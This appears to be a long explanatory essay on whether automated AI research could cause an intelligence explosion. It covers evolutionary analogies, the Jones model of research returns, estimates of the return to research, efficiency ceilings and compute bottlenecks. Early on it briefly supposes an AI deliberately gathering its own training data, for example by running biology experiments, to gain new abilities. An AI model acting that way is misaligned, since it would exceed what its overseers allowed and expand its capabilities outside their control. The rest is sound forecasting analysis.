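Pope starts with animals that have no culture. When each one dies, its learning is lost, and only the slight change in the species' genes carries over. Pope assumes, conservatively, that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion brain updates for each update to the genes. If culture preserves just one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns, it still advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. The figure treats an update to a brain as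 worth the same as an update to a gene pool. Nobody knows how to check this, although Pope suspects that the brain's updates are better, and the argument would still hold if the assumption were wrong by a large factor.

AI training has no comparable store of wasted learning. Developers usually put a great deal of compute into one large model and keep the result, rather than training millions of small models and deleting each one before slightly changing the design. Pope doubted that OpenAI had used as much compute to tune GPT-4's design as it used for the final training run. He may have guessed too low, given the estimate that experiments took about nine times as much of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 as final runs did. The main point still holds, because a ratio of nine is far below a billion.

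Pope still considers a fast takeoff possible. AI could speed up AI research, or it could deliberately gather training data that gave it new abilities, for example by running its own biology experiments. He expects each route to produce a smaller jump than human culture did. More importantly, he thinks evidence about these routes has to come from AI development, because neither occurred in evolution.

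One reply, *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, objects that Pope is too confident about the history. Human children today absorb far more from earlier generations than young chimpanzees do, but this does not show that an unusual capacity for such learning set off the human takeoff. Similarly, Chihuahuas differ greatly from wolves, but this does not show that their ancestors were unusually loyal. The reply also disputes Pope's claim that evolution completely failed to pass on learning, since chimpanzees, for instance, learn to use tools by watching their elders. If some culture existed long before humans took off, its arrival alone cannot explain the timing, and something else must have changed.

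AI may also have a milder form of the bottleneck. A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so whatever it works out during a task is lost unless someone saves it. Companies can keep records of this work and train the next model on them, and agents can leave notes for one another. Better ways of doing this could speed up progress noticeably, but AI systems already preserve a good deal, and evolution's jump was so large because it started from almost nothing.

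### The analogy tested input by input

The arguments so far concern why humans pulled ahead. How well human evolution predicts AI progress also depends on the resources available to evolution and to AI development.

Human brains could grow only within tight limits, because larger brains needed more food and a baby's head had to fit through the birth canal. Yudkowsky doubts that birth was a hard limit, because some people have unusually large heads and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. Human brains took about five million years to reach four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Training compute, which has been growing about fivefold a year, quadruples in roughly ten months. The comparison is inexact, because training compute covers the learning as well as the size of the system, but AI's hardware clearly grows much faster than the analogy suggests. This holds only while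 companies can get more chips. If a cycle of self-improvement ever takes only weeks, the number of chips will barely change between cycles, and hardware will contribute almost nothing to the acceleration.

Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to avoid this limit by making better use of existing computers. He drew encouragement from the fossil record, because hominins became far more intelligent without a hundredfold increase in brain size. AI's history since 2013 gives his view less support. Progress came with exponential growth in training compute, and most of the efficiency gains that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* accounts for, up to 2023, also depend on larger computers. Better software and more hardware have gone together, so neither record is clear evidence that an AI could keep improving itself through software alone.

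The effect of data on the speed of AI progress depends on how capable AI already is. Animals gain experience just by living, while developers have to collect examples or build practice environments. But developers also began with the written record of human culture, which took people thousands of years to produce and which a model can learn from in a single training run. Up to human level, this should make AI progress faster than the analogy suggests. Beyond that level, there is no writing by more capable minds to learn from, so AI will have to produce new knowledge and check it. This will make progress slower wherever checking requires waiting for something to happen in the physical world. Companies can offset some of this delay by giving every copy of a model what one copy has learned.

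Evolution searched blindly, without a researcher's ability to picture a goal and work backwards from it. It has produced a freely rotating wheel only a handful of times, including in a molecule that helps cells make energy, because the intermediate steps are hard to evolve. An engineer can start from the finished design. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, list other kinds of waste. Much of evolution's selection went into contests between immune systems and parasites, mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring, and selection often worked against intelligence because it required more energy and slower growth. Avoiding such waste might reduce the computation needed to evolve intelligence by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but they found no basis for choosing among these figures.

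Designers who can reason should get much more from each test than evolution did, which makes AI progress faster than the analogy with evolution suggests. But they can run far fewer tests, because a laboratory has to pay for each one, so progress that depends on large experiments is slower than the analogy suggests.

Yudkowsky draws a stronger conclusion from the comparison. Evolution took far longer to produce *Homo erectus* than to get from there to modern humans, so he would be astonished if engineers needed 80 years to bring AI to the level of *Homo erectus* and another 90 to bring it to ours. He calls human intelligence the icing on a cake that chimpanzees already have. But AI has gained much of what is distinctively human before some of the abilities we share with chimpanzees. Models have learned to write software and do mathematics while remaining much worse at operating a computer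 by looking at the screen, and worse still at making coffee. The short distance from ape to human is therefore a poor guide to how much work remains for AI, which could be less or more than the comparison suggests.

### Why observers always find that intelligence evolved

All these arguments treat Earth as a fair sample of what evolution does. Shulman and Bostrom explain why it may not be. Perhaps a smooth path leads from simple nervous systems to human-level intelligence, and evolution follows it on most planets with life. Or perhaps such intelligence takes extraordinary luck and appears on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of those planets. In both cases, everyone who evolves and wonders about the question lives on a planet where evolution produced human-level intelligence. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

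How strongly the evolution of intelligence on Earth suggests that intelligence evolves easily depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the *self-indication assumption*, you should favour theories on which more observers like you exist. There are many more such observers if intelligence evolves easily, so this rule supports easy evolution almost regardless of the biology, which some people find hard to accept. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if you were a random draw from the observers who actually exist. Every observer lives where intelligence evolved, so its evolution on Earth is no evidence of how easy it was, and you have to look at the details of how it evolved.

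If human evolution required several very unlikely steps, they should be spread roughly evenly over Earth's history, however much they differed in difficulty. To see why, suppose that burglars have two hours to open two locks. The first lock takes anything up to 200 hours and the second anything up to 20, with every time in the range equally likely. Very few burglars succeed, and those who do will have spent the same time on both locks on average, because a long time on either would have ruled them out. If evolution required five such steps in four billion years, the chance that a given one took five million years or less is about half a percent. Yudkowsky concludes that the passage from *Australopithecus* to modern humans was too short to be one of these steps.

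In slides on the same subject, Shulman notes that octopuses, crows and elephants all descend from something like a flatworm, so reaching their level of intelligence from there seems relatively easy. Human-level intelligence might then be easy too, or the last step up to it might be very hard, though the timing is evidence against this. The remaining possibility is that, by luck, the flatworm-like ancestor had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. In that case, engineers would need similar luck, or a design of their own that is as easy to improve.

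Shulman and Bostrom conclude that intelligence could still be exceedingly hard to evolve, but that the evidence rules out many of the ways it might be. The selection effect therefore weakens arguments that human-level AI must be feasible more than it weakens Yudkowsky's argument about takeoff speed, which relies on the short and apparently ordinary stretch of evolution from ape to human. Evolution has not produced anything more intelligent than people, so its record cannot show how quickly the returns fall above human level.

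## Why improvements get harder to find

Most technologies need more and more research to keep improving at the same pace. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) documents this in computer chips, farming, medicine and the US economy as a whole. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If AI software follows the same pattern, the self-improvement loop will speed up only if AI labour grows faster than the research needed for each improvement.

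### The Jones model

To work out whether AI labour would grow fast enough, researchers mostly use a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies. In the version for AI, *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *L* is the amount of research labour. Efficiency rises at a rate proportional to

*L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.6), because some of them try the same ideas or have to wait for each other's results.

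The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing by *A*, which gives the percentage growth rate of efficiency as

*L*^λ / *A*^β

If β is 0.4, each doubling of efficiency reduces the same team's percentage rate of improvement to about 76% of what it was. When β is above zero and the number of researchers is fixed, growth keeps slowing.

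Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* grows in step with *A*. Replacing *L* with *A* turns the growth rate into *A*^(λ − β). It rises as efficiency improves if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. The condition for acceleration is therefore that

*r* = λ / β

is above 1. This ratio is the return to research, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. It is useful because people's past work gives some evidence about it. In a field that grows at a steady rate, *L*^λ has to rise as fast as *A*^β, so each doubling of the workforce goes with λ/β doublings of efficiency.

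### Two cases

The table compares two loops in which the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. The second loop swaps the first loop's exponents.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research, *r* | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.87 | 1.15 |
| Time for the first ten doublings | 5.8 years | 20 years |
| Time for the next ten | 1.4 years | 81 years |

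Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. In the first case, the doublings take 12 months, 10.4 months, 9.1 months and so on, and even infinitely many of them would take only 12 / (1 − 0.87) months, or about 7.7 years. By the thirtieth doubling, software would be a billion times more efficient, and the next doubling would take less than six days. A training run that now takes 10²⁶ operations would take about 10¹⁷, which a single modern AI chip can do in a few minutes. Long before efficiency became infinite, the software would run out of room for improvement, or the improvement loop would be unable to run any faster.

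Whether a loop accelerates depends on *r*, but how strongly it accelerates also depends on λ. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) ignores duplication in its main illustrations, which amounts to setting λ at 1. With an *r* of 1.5, each doubling then takes 0.79 times as long as the last, instead of 0.87.

A loop that slows down can still be fast for a while. In one of Forethought's examples, *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but efficiency still improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year.

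### How fast algorithms have improved

Estimating *r* requires knowing how fast *A* has grown. Epoch AI's estimate that efficiency doubles about every eight months comes from 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. The researchers fitted an equation that uses a model's size, the amount of text it was trained on and its publication date to predict how well it guesses the next word. When newer models do better than older ones of the same size trained on the same amount of text, the researchers attribute the difference to algorithms.

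The method cannot separate better algorithms from better training text. It also leaves out techniques used after the main training run, such as prompting a model to reason step by step. The result depends on the exact equation, too. When Epoch AI pooled the ten versions of the equation that predicted best, the 95% interval for the doubling time widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. Better algorithms accounted for only 5% to 40% of the improvement in the models' predictions, and more computation accounted for the rest.

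The eight-month estimate, extended over 2014 to 2023, implies a gain of about 22,000-fold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* could account for about 3,360-fold, and for much less in small training runs. But a 3,360-fold gain over nine years still means a doubling about every nine months, which is close to the eight-month estimate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a method that doesn't depend on next-word prediction. It combines benchmark results into a capability score, then looks for newer models that match an older model's score with less training compute.

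The Jones loop strictly depends on how efficiently models *run*, because that determines how many AI researchers the chips can run. Forethought expects this efficiency to improve about as fast as training efficiency. It cites an informal analysis in which the cost of running models of equal performance halved about every 3.6 months, though part of that came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought settles on a doubling time of about six months for both kinds of efficiency, which is a reasonable compromise with the eight-month figure but not really a measurement.

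### Estimates of the return to research

The simplest way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In computer vision, efficiency doubled about every 9 months from 2012 to 2022, while the number of people publishing on the subject doubled about every 13 months, so *r* is roughly 13/9, or 1.44.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) shows how badly this shortcut can mislead. The paper uses unusually good data from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test proposed changes on a shared network of computers. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of 2.4. Fitting a version of the Jones model with random fluctuations and occasional jumps, including a large one in 2020 when Stockfish adopted a neural network, gives 0.83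 instead. The first estimate suggests a strongly accelerating loop and the second a slowing one, although the second, which is the better estimate, is too uncertain to rule out a value above 1. The measure of research effort is also debatable, since it counts tests and not the work of the people who thought of the changes.

Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress for each of four other kinds of software, so they combined each rate with broad starting assumptions about λ and β.

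| Field | Period | Central estimate of *r* | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed to learn a task) | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

Only the interval for logic solvers lies entirely above 1. The intervals also leave out some of the uncertainty, because calculating them requires assuming that the Jones model is right and that the number of published authors is a good measure of research effort. With one observation per field, nobody can check either assumption.

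A long data series can still give imprecise estimates. For the US economy from 1948 to 2014, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an *r* of about 0.32, and Erdil and colleagues got about 0.25 from the same series. But productivity and the number of researchers rose so closely together that the 66 yearly observations gave only about as much information for estimating λ and β separately as three independent observations would. The data could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. It would be strange if research had no effect, so this result is better taken as a sign that the data are weak.

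Forethought starts from the estimates for software and adjusts them upwards. It thinks *r* could be up to twice as high because techniques applied after training multiply the gains from better training. It suggests another factor of two because software progress also makes models able to do new things, which measures of efficiency mostly miss. Its best guess is that *r* is between about 1 and 4. The direction of both adjustments is plausible, but their size is a judgement. Forethought then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more computing power for experiments every year and researchers in a software-only loop would not. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that an *r* above 1 is not enough for an explosion if AI labour is a poor enough substitute for this computing power.

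Newer estimates are still close to the threshold. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that Ho and Whitfill found central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise to ten times today's within about a year and a half.

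Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to an assumption of the Jones model that underlies all these figures, which is that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. He finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model therefore has two conditions. Efficiency has to improve fast enough to supply more AI labour, and capability fast enough to keep shrinking the share of research tasks that only people can do. The return for each condition must be above 1, and a high return for one cannot make up for a low return for the other.

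He estimates the return for capability at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and the return for efficiency at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. The rate of efficiency progress, on which existing sources differ by a factor of ten, contributed the most uncertainty. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates led to an explosion, while 85% of those with the fastest fifth did.

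A value of 1.07 would also mean a very mild acceleration. If there were no duplication and efficiency were the only limit, each doubling would take about 96% as long as the last, which would be hard to tell apart from steady exponential growth over the first several doublings. Overall, the evidence makes an accelerating software loop a serious possibility, but it cannot settle whether *r* is above 1, let alone whether it would stay there as the easier improvements ran out.

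### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad criticises the claim that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that a claim this strong needs strong evidence from those who make it, and he gives several reasons to expect growth to slow down instead. Good ideas become harder to find, and chips are one of his main examples. A process with many necessary parts can go no faster than its slowest part allows. Physical limits eventually stop any technology from improving. Exponential growth in computing power has often brought only roughly linear gains in performance, for example in chess and weather forecasting.

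Thorstad also finds the positive arguments weak. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that a more intelligent designer should be able to produce a correspondingly more intelligent machine. Thorstad replies that even if this holds for differences among people, it may not hold for machines far more intelligent than people.

The Jones model already assumes that ideas get harder to find, but a loop can still accelerate if the research workforce grows fast enough. For chips, the research needed for each doubling rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times. That gives an *r*, the number of transistor doublings per doubling of research, of around 5. Forethought reports similar values of about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for the graphics chips used in AI, though it says these may be somewhat too high. Chip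 progress did not accelerate, because better chips did not automatically produce more chip researchers. A high *r* for hardware also doesn't show that *r* is high for software.

Whether gains look linear depends partly on the choice of scale, since linear progress in chess ratings is exponential progress in the odds of winning. The relevant quantity for AI self-improvement is how much more research gets done, and doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the labour on any scale. But if progress mostly requires cleverer researchers, having more researchers would not help much, and nobody has a good scale for how much more research a cleverer AI would do.

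His objection to Chalmers is harder to answer. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. Whether growth goes to infinity depends on the returns at every level of capability, so measurements over a limited range cannot confirm or rule it out unless one assumes a particular equation, such as the Jones model. An *r* above 1 today is some evidence for acceleration over the next few doublings, but much weaker evidence about the thirtieth doubling.

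Thorstad's argument is therefore strongest against the extreme claim he set out to criticise, and weaker against the possibility of a shorter burst of growth. Ten doublings would multiply the AI workforce a thousandfold on the same chips, and that could happen even if growth slowed soon afterwards.

### Ceilings on efficiency

A given set of chips has a limit on what it can do, however good the software is. Near that limit, *r* has to fall towards zero, because no amount of research can take the software past it. How long an acceleration lasts depends on how far away the limit is.

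Forethought sees no reason why the limit on improvement should lie just above human level, and cites human learning as evidence of room for improvement. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ operations per second were more likely than not enough to match the human brain. Over 20 years of growing up, that is roughly 6 × 10²³ operations, while the largest AI training runs use just over 10²⁶. To learn with as little computation as a person, AI training would need to become about 160 times more efficient, which means doubling its efficiency a little over seven times. In the accelerating case in the table, that would take just under five years. The estimate for the brain could be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more in either direction, and people may be far from the most efficient learners possible.

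Progress could also stop well before the ultimate limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several possible reasons. The best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible algorithm of any kind. The available data may not contain what a model needs to learn certain skills, especially skills that rely on knowledge people cannot easily put into words. The process may also stall because of a weakness in the AI that started it. Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at very different levels.

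Acceleration would end before efficiency reached its ceiling. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) calculates the ratio of how much each improvement adds to later research to how much harder it makes the next improvement. Progress accelerates while this ratio is above 1. In his simplest model with a ceiling, the ratio falls in proportion to the remaining distance to the ceiling, provided that each improvement keeps adding the same amount to research. A ratio that starts at 1.5 would therefore reach 1 after a third of the distance. If there were room for 30 doublings of efficiency, acceleration would last for about ten of them. A scientific breakthrough could raise the ceiling and restart the acceleration.

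Burtsev's model also includes the delay before an improvement in one system helps to build the next. However much research a company does, the effect of an improvement can multiply by at most the ratio in each development cycle. With a ratio of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the effect could grow by at most half every six months. More chips or staff could speed up progress without changing the ratio.

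In the Jones model, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this no longer holds if the generation time has a minimum. Suppose capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, capability soon becomes enormous but never reaches infinity.

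According to the paper, an explosion would plausibly go through several phases. Progress is exponential at first, at the pace of human research. The growth rate then climbs as AI takes over the work and each round of improvement gets shorter. Once the rounds cannot get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, and it levels off as the software approaches its ceiling. The growth rate would rise in the second phase because fast automated steps replace slow human ones. That can happen only once, so the rise would end, even though it would look like the start of growth without limit.

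The paper also points out that the usual version of the Jones model describes an explosion in the *amount* of AI labour, with each AI researcher no cleverer than before. A company could also direct some of its research towards making models more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that was more useful. The model is therefore a rough lower bound on what a loop could do, but only if its other assumptions hold, including that there is enough computing power to test all the new ideas.

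## Whether experiments need more computing power

The usual form of the Jones model counts only research labour as an input. But AI researchers rarely know in advance whether an idea will work, so they test it by training or running models. A company that had automated its research could soon have millions of AI systems doing research but no more chips for experiments than before. Tadepalli left experiment compute out of his model and notes that a shortage of it could slow progress. How much it would slow progress depends on how far better thinking can make up for missing experiments.

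### Where research compute goes

OpenAI spent only about 10% of its research compute on final training runs in 2024. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found that the share was also low at two Chinese companies that published their accounts when they went public, at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments of various sizes, synthetic training data, models that were never released and other research. OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much as either of the others, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on a company's size.

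The percentages are rough, because Denain and Wu had to guess how efficiently the companies used their chips and what they paid for them. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one family of video models, and would be about 12% without it. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of computation than of spending, which is what the percentages measure, because chips sit idle more often during experiments while researchers fix errors or restart failed jobs.

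OpenAI and Anthropic have also spent more on compute for research and training than on running models for customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on running models for users. For Anthropic in 2025, it estimates $4.1 billion and $2.7 billion. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), serving customers took $2.4 billion of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, and training, research and internal use took at least an estimated $5.9 billion. Anthropic said that customers wanted more compute than it had, so keeping chips for research presumably cost it sales. Companies clearly value research compute, but they made these choices while good researchers were scarce, and might choose differently if research labour were almost free.

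### A ceiling on research speed

To work out what almost free labour would do, economists use the constant-elasticity production function,

*Y* = [*αK*^ρ + (1 − *α*)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *K* is experiment compute, *L* is research labour and *Y* is the research effort they produce together, with all three set to 1 today. The weight *α* (alpha) is the percentage by which effort would rise today if compute rose by 1%. The parameter ρ (rho) describes how easily one input replaces the other, and is linked to the elasticity of substitution σ (sigma) by

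σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

When ρ is below zero, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements.

If *L* grows without limit while *K* stays at 1, and ρ is negative, *L*^ρ approaches zero and *Y* approaches *α*^(1/ρ). With equal weights and a ρ of −0.4, that is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7. Research could never exceed about 5.7 times today's speed, however many AI researchers the company ran. With a ρ of −0.2, the limit is 32 times today's speed.

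| ρ | σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |

The values in the last column vary enormously, while those in the third barely change. If a company only doubled its research labour, effort would rise by 38% with a ρ of −0.4 and by 41% with a ρ of 0. Nobody could reliably detect that difference in real data, even though effort has a low ceiling with the first value of ρ and no ceiling with the second.

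The ceilings also depend on the weight given to compute. A weight of two thirds lowers them from 5.7 and 32 to 2.8 and 7.6, while a weight of one third raises them to 16 and 243. Duplicated work would further lower the ceiling on actual progress. With a λ of 0.6, as in the accelerating example in the previous section, 32 times the effort speeds up progress only eightfold.

### Epoch AI's argument from manufacturing

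Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that a software-only loop would probably hit such a ceiling early. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it used Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate of σ between labour and capital in US manufacturing. That estimate was about 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of roughly −0.4. At that value, according to Epoch AI, the loop would stall before software became ten times more efficient.

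The paper does not show its calculation, but the production function gives a similar answer. Suppose AI labour grows in step with efficiency. With equal weights, the first 1% increase in labour adds 0.5% to research effort, and each further 1% adds less as labour outgrows compute. The loop accelerates only while a 1% increase in labour adds more than 1/*r*% to research effort, where *r* is the return to research. If *r* is 3, acceleration ends once efficiency has risen 5.7-fold, and if *r* is 2 or less, the loop never accelerates.

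Epoch AI also reports that, of the kinds of software it had studied, AI had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each around three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that compute helps, but labour might still be able to replace it. Epoch AI adds that researchers had already automated much of their programming, first with code libraries and then with language models, yet progress had not sped up dramatically. It calls all this evidence low-quality. It treats a runaway software loop as unlikely by default, but does not rule it out.

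### Davidson's replies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson accepts that compute might become a bottleneck, but thinks that figures from other industries make it look much more severe than it is.

One problem is that economists usually estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas a software loop would change it by many factors of ten. Most estimates also cover short periods. Over longer periods, firms adapt how they work to use whatever is plentiful, and a ρ of about 0 describes long-run economic growth well. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AIs could reorganise research in days or weeks. In principle, they could even replace an experiment by doing the neural network's arithmetic in their heads. This would be extremely wasteful, but it means that the ceiling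 cannot strictly hold if labour is unlimited.

Davidson also thinks AI research offers ways to save on compute that a factory lacks. With abundant labour, a company could test ideas on much smaller models, design experiments more carefully, stop failing ones early and rewrite code to run faster. Estimates from manufacturing also don't cover workers who become cleverer as well as more numerous. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best one.

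For these reasons, Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, which puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. He concludes that bottlenecks in this range would matter little until labour had grown about 100,000-fold. The table suggests they would matter sooner, since effort with 1,000 times the labour is already only a third as high at −0.2 as at 0. Davidson derived his range for ρ from his judgement about the ceiling, so it isn't independent evidence. He points out that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

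His strongest reply is that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. In the production function, doubling both inputs doubles effort for any value of ρ. The loop then accelerates whenever *r* is above 1, as it does when labour is the only input.

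Sceptics can answer that only experiments close in size to the leading models count. On this view, an experiment that uses 1% of a company's chips for a month will still use 1% after the software improves, because the company will want to test a more capable model. Davidson replies that AI could learn to extrapolate from smaller experiments. He adds that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of these large experiments anyone could run has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

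History gives less reason to trust extrapolation from small experiments. Most of the efficiency gains that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* identified increase with computing power, so small tests would have undervalued them. The cost of experiments may also fall more slowly than the cost of AI labour, because experiments consist largely of training models, while AI labour consists of running them. If the two inputs are complements, the one that improves more slowly will limit the speed of progress.

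Another argument from history concerns which input is scarce today. Since 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet set off the current boom, the compute available for AI experiments has grown about 100-million-fold and the labour perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If ρ is −0.4 and the two inputs have equal weights today, compute must have been so scarce in 2012 that doubling the number of researchers would have increased research effort by less than 2%, which is hard to believe. If the inputs instead had equal weights in 2012, labour is the scarce one now, and unlimited labour would increase effort at least 10,000-fold. The ceiling of 5.7 therefore depends on assuming that the weights are equal today rather than at some other time.

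Sceptics can escape this by saying that larger models need larger experiments. Counted in useful experiments, compute may hardly have outgrown labour at all.

Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year. That leaves a good chance that a lack of compute or something else would prevent it, and he isn't sure that he and Epoch AI disagree about the conclusion.

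### Four companies and two opposite answers

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in AI research itself. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering various years between 2014 and 2024.

Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace people with compute will buy a lot more compute per employee. A company that needs the two in fixed proportions will not. If *K* is research compute, *H* is the number of staff, *w* is the wage and *c* is the price of compute, then

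ln(*K*/*H*) = σ ln(*w*/*c*) + constant

so σ is the slope of a line through the data. Compute did become much cheaper, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. The slope came out at 2.58, which makes compute and labour good substitutes and removes the ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu then repeated the calculation using the number of near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. They calculated this number by dividing each company's research compute by the compute used to train its models. The cost of each experiment is the price of compute multiplied by the size of a training run. Training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, so experiments became more expensive relative to wages. If companies could easily have replaced experiments with people, compute's share of their spending should have fallen, but it rose. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. The model does not allow negative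 values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

The two calculations use the same companies, years and prices, and differ only in whether they assume that the compute needed for a useful experiment grows with the leading models. Even with a generous allowance for data errors, the first estimate stays above about 1.3 and the second below about 0.7, so neither range includes the threshold of 1. The table shows what σ implies for a software-only loop if the compute available for experiments is fixed and the compute each one needs does not fall.

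| Elasticity of substitution | When growth in efficiency becomes explosive |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | *r* is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | *r* × (1 − *α*) is above 1 |
| Below 1 | Only if ideas get *easier* to find as software improves |

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition implausible, because if it held, a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI. A σ below 1 still allows a large temporary speed-up, up to the ceiling.

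The version with near-frontier experiments may be better. Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the right measure, taking the size of training runs into account should not have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely. However, that version also has weaker data. Nobody has published how much research compute these companies used each year, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at the same value for every company in every year. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed much. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the very close statistical fit is not strong evidence that the estimate is right.

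The ratio of one third may be wrong even for 2024. Denain and Wu's figures imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on everything else as on final training runs. The discrepancy probably arises because OpenAI counts many experiments as training. This kind of error would affect σ only if it changed over time. One critic calculates that the method implies OpenAI spent around $30 million on research compute in 2023 and 2024 combined, but the company reportedly spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024 alone.

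The headcount and wage data are also uncertain, because the headcounts include staff who do no research and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Companies may also have bought more compute because they discovered that larger models worked better, whatever the price, and the method would wrongly count this as a response to cheaper chips. The data also include no leading company whose compute stopped growing, which is the case that matters most for a software-only loop. OpenAI's cloud computing bill, for example, rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

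### What compute does to the return to research

Anson Ho and Whitfill examined the intermediate case, where σ is 1. More labour then always helps and there is no ceiling, but the loop gets only labour's share of the benefit, so *r* must be multiplied by 1 − *α*.

Ho and Whitfill estimated *α* from spending. In a competitive market, a company that spends sensibly will divide its money between inputs in proportion to what each contributes. OpenAI's 2024 budget allotted $1 billion to research compute and $700 million to salaries, which makes compute's share 59%. Counting only research staff, but including their stock and a broader range of research costs, raises it to about 75%. Ho and Whitfill used the midpoint, 67%. That leaves a third for labour, so their central values of *r* fall from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6. By this estimate, automating research would speed it up at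 first, but each doubling of efficiency would then take longer than the last.

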